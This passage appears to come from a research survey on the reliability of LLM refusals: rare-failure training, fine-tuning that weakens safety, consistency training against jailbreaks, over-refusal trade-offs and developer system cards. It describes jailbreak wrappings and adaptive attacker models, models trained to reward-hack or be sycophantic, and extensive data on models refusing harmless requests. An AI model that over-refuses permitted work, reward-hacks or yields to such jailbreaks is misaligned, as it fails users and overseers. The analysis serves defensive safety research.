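One remedy is to give bad answers more weight in training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward of the worst fraction α of answers. Suppose a refusal earns 1 and a harmful answer, which occurs once in a thousand samples, earns −10. Eliminating the harmful answer raises the overall average by 0.011, from 0.989 to 1, but raises the average of the worst 10% by 0.11, from 0.89 to 1, so the failure counts ten times as much.

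One method based on conditional value at risk (CVaR) trains a single model and lets the user choose α, the share of worst answers to focus on, when running it. The main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters. On a harm-reduction task, it scored 8.54 on the worst 20% of its answers (higher is safer), compared with 5.57 for a model trained with an earlier CVaR method on the worst 90%. The score measures only harmfulness, so it would not show whether the model refuses harmless requests. The strictest training level was α = 0.1, or the worst 10% of answers, and an answer that appears once in a thousand samples makes up only 1% of that group. CVaR also cannot give extra weight to an answer that is never sampled in training.

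Zhao and colleagues address the sampling problem directly. They train a second model to produce bad answers, much like the proposal in importance sampling, and then lower the main model's probability of giving them. The second model aims to sample each answer s in proportion to

P(s) × exp(−β × r(s))

where P(s) is the main model's probability of the answer, r(s) is its reward, and β sets how strongly to favor low rewards. The main model also continues its ordinary reward training.

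The first test used a small model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the exact probability of an offensive completion could be calculated. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. The new method reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. In tests on models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, the new method also gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very bad answers. Average performance does not measure over-refusal separately. The method may also help less with models that already fail very rarely, because the second model then has few bad answers to learn from.

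Schwarzer and Niekum focus on the riskiest prompts rather than the riskiest answers. The version of their training that changed a small Qwen model least reduced the highest probability of the unwanted behavior among unseen prompts about 400-fold in the password game and 50-fold on real user prompts.

### Later fine-tuning can weaken refusals

People often fine-tune a finished model, which can undo some of its safety training even when the new data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including a follow-up experiment, this gave 150 versions, which they tested on 440 unsafe requests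 from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark.

After fine-tuning on either dataset, both models complied with more unsafe requests, and their results varied more across repeated tests of the same model at T = 0.7. In the most extreme case, two versions of Llama that differed only in random seed complied with 73% and 82% of requests. Sampling noise alone would typically spread five such scores over no more than about five points, so differences in training probably contributed, but this was the largest gap among many comparisons.

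The fine-tuned Llama models complied more often on average at T = 0.7 than at T = 0. But the ranges overlapped, so a researcher who had trained only one version could have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

In the follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance rose much less, which suggests that the new content caused most of the earlier increase. GPT-4o-mini became safer after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, possibly because the company adds its own safeguards.

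The study describes its open-weight models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions. If the experiments used the base versions, some of the increase may come from models learning to follow instructions rather than losing their refusals.

Other studies find that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the setup. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data in nine languages raised compliance with adversarial prompts up to fourfold in some settings. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark and judge.

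Qi and colleagues suggest that shallow alignment explains part of the damage. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but task data often starts directly with the answer. Fine-tuning corrects this mismatch by greatly changing the first few tokens, where the model's refusals are also concentrated. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten updates and reached only 14.9% after more than 600.

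They therefore tested a training objective that limits how much fine-tuning changes the first five tokens of a response. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rate of harmful answers was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after standard fine-tuning, while the summary score fell only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1. The constraint reduced performance more on math problems, lowering accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. The recovery-trained model also did better, giving harmful answers 2.1% of the time after standard fine-tuning on the same summaries. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can enforce the constrained objective, but nobody can force it on people who fine-tune a downloaded model themselves.

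## Training models to answer reworded requests alike

Even after a model is trained against unusual decoding settings, its refusals can still vary with the wording of the request. An ordinary paraphrase can raise the probability of compliance from almost zero to 28%. Consistency training tries to remove such differences by using the model's own behavior as the training target. If the model refuses a plain harmful request, it is trained to give the same refusal when irrelevant text surrounds that request.

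In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this approach on jailbreaks and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when that opinion is wrong. They call the plain request the clean prompt and the version with added text the wrapped prompt. Because the model supplies its own training targets, developers do not have to write new example answers each time they change their guidelines or build a more capable model.

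### Matching answers or activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. The model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. If y is the answer to the clean prompt, training minimizes

−log P(y | wrapped prompt)

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations while it reads the prompt, and uses no answers at all. It minimizes the average of

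‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over the model's layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. Restricting the loss to shared final tokens made training more stable, but it also makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text after the request.

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped HarmBench requests in role-play, added text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, with its reasoning turned off. DPO here trains the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the wrapped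 one.

| Measure | Original | ACT | BCT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% | 83.7% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which are written in the style of jailbreaks. The XSTest change is less certain because it amounts to ten of 86 prompts. ACT caused fewer refusals on WildJailbreak but left more than half of the ClearHarm jailbreaks working. BCT's effect on harmless prompts also varied by model. On Gemma 3 27B, it cut successful ClearHarm jailbreaks from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of WildJailbreak prompts answered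 fell from 97.1% to 89.4%.

Some of the over-refusal comes from choices in the experiment. The training pairs contained no harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, so a model could meet the objective by refusing everything that looked like a jailbreak. A model that had learned to ignore the wrapping would still have answered the harmless requests inside it. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the problem, and they report that other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal. The measurements are also uncertain because the judge, another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the researchers' judgments on only 79% of 104 answers to harmless prompts, though the researchers had chosen difficult cases.

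### Training on the model's own samples

In BCT, the target answers stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model in training, the student, write new answers to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. For token y_t, after the tokens y_<t, the penalty is

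log P_student(y_t | y_<t, wrapped prompt) − log P_teacher(y_t | y_<t, clean prompt)

The penalty is positive when the student gives the token more probability than the teacher. Its average over tokens sampled from the student is the KL divergence used in the previous section, with the student replacing the safety-trained model and the teacher replacing the base model. It is called the reverse KL because the average is over the student's answers rather than the teacher's.

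Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, and the student complies 2% of the time and the teacher 0.1%. A complying token then gets a penalty of log(0.02 / 0.001), or about 3.0, and a refusing token gets about −0.02. Training therefore strongly penalizes the rare compliant answer whenever the student samples it. In BCT, the student trains only on the teacher's refusal, so the compliant answer becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely.

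Sampling from the student also covers more of its output distribution. In the jailbreak experiments, BCT used one fixed answer per prompt. On-policy training sampled eight answers per prompt at each step for two Qwen models (T = 1.5) and three for GPT-OSS-20B (T = 1). Over 18 passes through the data, Qwen3-4B produced 144 answers to each prompt. An answer whose probability stayed at 1% throughout would have a 76% chance of appearing at least once. At 0.01%, the chance would be only 1.4%, so on-policy training still rarely samples very unlikely answers.

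The teacher also limits how far into an answer the correction extends. If its own safety training is shallow, the penalty would fall mainly on the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

### Results against an attacker that adapts

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests and their jailbroken versions. Against a fixed set of new jailbreaks, BCT and on-policy training did about equally well, with attack success rates of 0 to 4%. They then trained a separate attacker model against each version of each model. The attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts for each of 83 test requests. It could use the target's earlier answers to improve its next prompt. Even one success in these attempts counted as a failure of the defense.

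| Model | Training | Attack success | Science questions (GPQA) | Math (MATH-500) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | on-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
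| Qwen3-8B | on-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BCT | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | on-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

According to the abstract, models successfully defended against about 99% of requests after on-policy training and 87% after BCT. The figures in the table average 99.6% and 90.4%, and another passage gives an average attack success rate of 5% for BCT, so the BCT figure is uncertain. GPT-OSS-20B defended against every request after BCT, but this is weak evidence of safety because the model could no longer answer most ordinary questions. Without that model, the average defense rate for BCT is about 86%.

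On-policy training preserved capabilities better than BCT overall, but "minimal" in the title is an overstatement, since Qwen3-8B lost more than 20 percentage points on math, almost as much as under BCT. The methods also differed in more than the source of the answers. BCT used a learning rate ten times higher and one answer per prompt, while on-policy training used several. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

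Han and colleagues write that BCT made GPT-OSS-20B refuse far more often than it should, but they give no results on harmless prompts for any of the jailbreak-trained models. They used their harmless set, Safe-SAGE-Eval, only in a separate experiment on safety warnings. There, the teacher saw a relevant safety fact, such as the need for ventilation when handling dry ice, and the student learned to mention it without being shown it. The harmless prompts cover the same subjects without the hazard. After on-policy training, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored at least as well on these prompts as before, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

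Each score is the average of nine results, one for each of nine thresholds from 0 to 100%. Each result is the share of safety facts for which the model answered at least the threshold percentage of harmless prompts. Most of the thresholds are high, so a model that answered 95% of the prompts for every fact would score only 0.56. Llama's fall to 0.81 therefore probably reflects a small number of extra refusals. The judge also counted only one-sentence refusals as failures, so it may have missed longer ones.

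### Training on calm answers and testing refusals

Consistency training on one problem may change how a model handles another. Researchers who compared four consistency methods in June 2026 trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers, then tested it on 179 clearly harmful requests from ClearHarm. The training data came from conversations of up to 20 turns about 50 ordinary user prompts and 15 math puzzles. They selected points where the model had become frustrated and used its calm answer to the original question as the target. This gave 1,868 examples for BCT, none designed to teach refusal.

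According to the paper's appendix, the refusal rate on ClearHarm started at 0.49 and rose to 0.87 after BCT, but fell to between 0.34 and 0.39 after ACT and two related methods, which match the model's attention patterns or the states of its feed-forward layers. Fine-tuning on the same number of general instructions, with no consistency objective, raised it to 0.65, so ordinary fine-tuning could explain about 40% of the gain from BCT.

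However, the main text presents the same 0.49 and 0.87 as attack success rates, and concludes that BCT made the model less safe because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure. The starting value doesn't show which label is correct, since a model that refuses 49% of requests complies with about 51%. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the result shows only that training on frustration changed the refusal rate considerably, not whether the rate rose or fell.

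The same researchers also trained five models directly on jailbreaks, and BCT made almost no difference. The average attack success rate on ClearHarm was 35% before BCT and 36% after. Matching attention patterns instead lowered the average to 27%, but raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 6% to 27%. Training ran for only 500 steps and changed a small set of added parameters, which may explain why BCT did much worse than in the Google DeepMind experiments.

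### Models learn to ignore cues, not to judge them

The clean prompt is a good standard only if the added text is irrelevant. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested what happens when the added text is sometimes right. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The hint was correct in 239 of them. They compared BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching, which rewards the model for choosing the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it.

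All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less, but they reduced the following of correct hints at least as much. On Gemma, the drop for correct hints was 1.10 to 1.32 times the drop for wrong ones. On Llama, it was 1.24 to 1.36 times for three of the methods and 3.55 times for BCT, mainly because BCT barely reduced the following of wrong hints. The drop for correct hints is a natural result of the objective, since a model that ignores every hint satisfies it perfectly. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that took the correctness of the hint into account, but this mostly weakened the effect overall.

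The position of the hint also mattered. Every training hint came before the question. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Rate matching on Llama depended least on position. BCT with training hints in four different positions worked better when the hint came at the end of the prompt, but the trained models still did not distinguish correct hints from wrong ones.

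Only part of this applies to refusals. Gupta and colleagues tested two small models that answered with a single letter, and they included no harmful requests. The dependence on position transfers better, because jailbreaks can also put text before or after a request, and ACT is known to work less well when the text comes last. The loss of correct hints raises a plausible concern, because context can legitimately change whether a request is harmful. For example, a bank may ask how a scam works so that it can warn its customers. If consistency training teaches a model to ignore such context, the model may refuse, but tests with multiple-choice hints don't measure how often this would happen.

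### Why the same prompt can still get different answers

Consistency across wordings does not imply consistency across samples. For a randomly chosen wording, the variance of the refusal-or-compliance label is

Var(p_i) + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

where p_i is the compliance probability for wording i. The first term measures differences between wordings, and the second measures random variation when the wording stays the same. Perfect consistency makes the first term zero. The second can remain.

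Suppose a model complies with a plain request 1.8% of the time and with a jailbroken version 30% of the time. If training makes the model respond to the jailbroken version exactly as it does to the plain one, it will comply with each 1.8% of the time. That is a large improvement for the jailbroken version, but 100 tries of either prompt would still have an 84% chance of producing at least one compliant answer, as in the first section's worked example.

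On-policy training is designed to produce this outcome, because its penalty averages zero when the student reproduces the teacher's whole distribution, including the rare compliant answers. For BCT, Irpan and colleagues kept only refusals as targets, so a request that the model answers 1.8% of the time would nearly always enter the training data with a refusal. Repeated training on these refusals could push compliance below 1.8%. After reading a sample of answers, Irpan and colleagues also suggest that BCT may make a model's answers less varied. Neither they nor Han and colleagues measured how often repeated answers to one prompt change from refusal to compliance.

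The number of answers per prompt shows how little these experiments can reveal about sampling noise:

| Study | Answers per prompt in training | Answers per prompt in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | one for BCT, none for ACT | not reported |
| Han and colleagues, jailbreaks | one for BCT, three or eight per step for on-policy training | one per attack prompt, with up to 40 different prompts per request |
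| Gupta and colleagues | one for BCT, none for ACT or attention matching, 256 for rate matching | one greedy answer |

The June 2026 comparison likewise counted one result for each of its 179 ClearHarm prompts. The 40 attempts in the adaptive test come closest to repeated sampling, but each used a new prompt, and the models answered at a temperature of 0 or 0.6. Even if the attempts were independent, 40 failures would be consistent with a success probability as high as about 7% per attempt. To test for sampling noise directly, an evaluator would need to send each clean and wrapped prompt many times, before and after training, at the temperature people use.

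Consistency training can spread a teacher's errors as well as its refusals. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42% of runs. They did not test over-refusal, but if a model consistently refuses a harmless request, that refusal would become the training target for every rewording of the request.

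Some consistency methods could make an intermittent mistake more consistent. One of the seven samples three answers and trains on the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. Refusals may well score highly, because their stock phrases are easy to predict. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 60% of the time and its refusals always score higher than its helpful answers. The highest-scoring of three answers would then be a refusal 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Training on that answer would make the model more consistent by making it refuse the harmless request almost every time.

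## Safe completions, system cards and the refusal of harmless requests

Many harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so training a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably often makes it refuse harmless ones too. SafeDecoding, *ShallowDefend* and consistency training all had this side effect. Refusal-gated decoding mostly avoids the side effect, but only because it leaves the model's refusal policy unchanged.

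### How a shift towards refusal affects similar prompts

In the first section's worked example, the model's choice depends on the lead, which is the refusing option's score minus the complying option's. At T = 1, the compliance probability is 1 / (1 + exp(lead)). Suppose training adds 3 to the lead for every prompt. The table shows the effect on four invented requests.

| Request | Lead before | Compliance before | Compliance after | Ten answers disagree, before | Ten answers disagree, after |
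|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 4 | 1.8% | 0.09% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Borderline harmful | 0 | 50% | 4.7% | 99.8% | 38% |
| Harmless but alarming | −2 | 88% | 27% | 72% | 96% |
| Plainly harmless | −8 | 99.97% | 99.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The shift makes the model about 20 times less likely to comply with the plainly harmful request. But the model now usually refuses the harmless request that sounds alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, and its responses to that request are less consistent than before. Under greedy decoding, the model would go from always answering this request to always refusing it.

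Training would have to add 7 to every lead to bring compliance with the borderline harmful request down to 0.09% as well. The model would then answer the alarming but harmless request less than 1% of the time, so the mistaken refusal would also be stable.

Real training affects some prompts more than others. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how far the effect of refusal training spreads to similar harmless requests. They asked GPT-4o to remove the harm from each request in a refusal-training set and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one for help retrieving them legally. They call the remaining harmless wording a refusal trigger, because the model being trained learns to associate it with refusal.

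They then trained a version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to remove its refusals. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples made up 80% of the training objective's weight, it still refused 71%. It refused 45% of rewritten versions only loosely related to the harmful requests.

### Retraining on harmless versions of harmful requests

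The proposed remedy is to pair these harmless versions with helpful answers and use them as the harmless part of the training data. The training data then contains similar requests, one refused and one answered, and the model has to learn what separates them. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a common training set.

The table averages their results over three sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones. Both models started without refusals.

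| Model and training | Harmless examples | Harmful prompts not refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | before training | 83.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | general instructions | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | harmless versions | 4.4% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | general instructions | 2.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | harmless versions | 13.3% | 16.2% |
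| Qwen2.5 | before training | 85.5% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | general instructions | 0.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | harmless versions | 3.2% | 28.5% |

The new examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but the models also refused fewer harmful prompts. Over-refusal in the fine-tuned models remained, on average, four to seven times its original level, although the paper's text describes it as falling below that level. Both fine-tuned models still refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are harmless requests designed to provoke refusals.

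The examples worked best when they closely resembled the harmful requests. With these, Llama 3 refused 21% of ordinary user questions and failed to refuse 8% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark. With more loosely related examples, it refused 55 to 60% of the ordinary questions and failed to refuse about 4% of the harmful prompts.

The comparison probably exaggerates the method's advantage, because the models trained on general instructions were unusually poor. The fine-tuned Llama 3 refused 96% of grade-school math problems. Xue and colleagues also tried the recovery training described earlier, in which a model learns to refuse after a harmful opening. Their version made Llama 2 refuse 51% of the math problems, whereas the original by Qi, Panda and colleagues barely changed math scores. The judge checked only for refusal phrases, so it would have missed refusals with unusual wording.

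### Adaptive contrastive decoding

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, tried to reduce over-refusal without training. They noticed that when a model refuses a harmless request, the candidates for its first token often still include one that could begin a helpful answer. When asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Qwen3-8B gave a probability of 60.8% to "I", which began its refusal, and 0.87% to "Kill", which could begin a helpful answer.

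Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), runs the model twice at each of the first ten tokens. One run sees only the user's request, and the other also sees the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" The program then chooses a token as follows:

1. It subtracts the plain run's scores from the other run's and applies the softmax function. The result, D, is highest for the tokens that the instruction to refuse favors most.
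2. It checks whether both runs have the same top token, and whether the plain run gives its top token at least 90% of the probability that the other run gives its own.
3. If both conditions hold, the program treats the refusal as justified and scores each token v as P_refuse(v) + 4.5 × D(v), where P_refuse is the probability under the instruction to refuse. Otherwise it uses P_refuse(v) − 4.5 × D(v), which favors tokens that don't begin a refusal.
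4. It picks the highest-scoring token among those with at least 1% of the plain run's top probability. This is the min-p rule with a fraction of 0.01. At 0.1, the rule would have excluded "Kill".

In the Call of Duty example, the subtraction raised "Kill" to about 90%, and the model explained how to play the game. The table shows average refusal rates over three sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones, all with greedy decoding.

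| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before → after | Harmful prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% → 16.6% | 99.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% → 33.0% | 99.7% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% → 7.9% | 99.4% → 99.7% |

On average, over-refusal fell by 10.35 percentage points. Refusals of harmful prompts rose negligibly, by 0.13 points according to the abstract but 0.07 according to these results. The two figures differ because the paper gives Llama's original refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts as 100% in one place and 99.5% in another.

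With AdaCD, which chooses adaptively between adding and subtracting, the models refused 19.2% of harmless prompts and 99.6% of harmful ones. When the program always subtracted, they refused 14.8% and 97.5%, respectively. When it always added, they refused 48.0% and 99.9%.

AdaCD treats confident refusals as correct and low-confidence refusals as mistakes, so it cannot fix a confident refusal of a harmless request. With AdaCD, Gemma still refused 62.6% of the OR-Bench prompts. The same rule could also push a model towards answering a harmful request that it would have refused with low confidence. The test would rarely show this, because its harmful prompts were plain requests that the models already refused more than 99% of the time. Even so, the share of AdvBench prompts that Llama failed to refuse rose from 1.2% to 2.7%.

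Qi, Lyu and colleagues also tested ordinary sampling with a top-p of 0.9. Average over-refusal changed by less than three points for every model between T = 0 and T = 0.8, though the higher temperature may have changed the decision on individual prompts.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Refusal training divides requests into those the model should answer fully and those it should refuse. Dual-use requests fit neither group well, because a general answer may be harmless while a detailed one could help someone cause harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 to handle these requests.

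In one example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had refusal training, answered the neutrally worded prompt in full. It refused the other, which began by asking how to light the material from a distance.

Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer earns

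reward = h × s

Helpfulness, h, runs from 0 to 1 and includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. Safety, s, is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor one. These invented scores show the effect on a dual-use request:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
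| General explanation with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation without dangerous details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The safe explanation receives the highest reward, and the bare refusal receives little more than the dangerous instructions. If the user clearly intends harm, the policy still requires a refusal, even when the requested information is general.

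Yuan and colleagues tested models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, collecting four answers per prompt from each model. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. They compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

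| Prompts | Effect in the controlled comparison | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | similar safety, helpfulness up by more than 1 point | safe answers up 10 percentage points, more helpful |
| Dual-use | safer, slightly more helpful | safe answers up 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Harmless | similar safety, slightly more helpful | safer, more helpful |

In the controlled comparison, which is better evidence for the method itself, safety improved mainly on dual-use prompts. On harmful prompts about illegal activity, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe. The study measures over-refusal only indirectly, through the helpfulness rating, in which a bare refusal scores 1.

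OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to allow more general information, and the automated judge applied the company's policies. Human reviewers, who did not see those policies, provided a more independent check on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%.

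### What a sampling accident costs

When a refusal-trained model fails to refuse, it may give the full harmful answer. A safe-completion model has also learned to give general answers without dangerous details, so its failures may be less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, Yuan and colleagues rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

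Suppose two models have these shares of serious failures and each gives an unsafe answer to a prompt 1% of the time. After 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one seriously harmful answer is 35% for the first and 14% for the second. After 1,000 tries, it is 99% and 77%. Making failures less severe therefore protects much more against occasional accidents than against a user who keeps trying.

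The reward also does little to reduce very rare failures, because training seldom samples them. Yuan and colleagues report averages over the four answers to each prompt, so their results don't show how often the same prompt gets both safe and unsafe answers.

Safe completions also make flip rates harder to interpret. If a model refuses a dual-use request once and gives a safe overview the next time, a judge with three labels may record a flip from refusal to partial answer, even though both responses follow the policy. Measuring severity would distinguish this change from one that reveals dangerous details.

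### What developers report about current models

Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and an over-refusal rate among the lowest of the company's recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

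Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which still block some harmless uses. If a classifier reads only the request and applies a fixed threshold, it will make the same decision, whether right or wrong, each time it gets that request, however the model samples its answer.

Anthropic partly addresses those mistakes by giving some users different access. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describes a trusted-access program, alongside safeguards during training and while the model is running.

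OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The test used difficult requests from real users and from people trying to make the model fail. OpenAI cautions in a September 2026 update to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in a test does not establish reliability in other settings. The rule of three shows that the same is true of refusals.

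Readers can infer little about repeated attempts from an average refusal rate unless it comes with the number of answers per prompt and the variation between prompts. Anthropic found that the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the developer interface without that prompt. A rate measured on the website may therefore be too favorable for an application that uses the interface without the prompt. Developers who can also set the temperature, as Google Cloud allows, would need to repeat the test at the temperature they plan to use.
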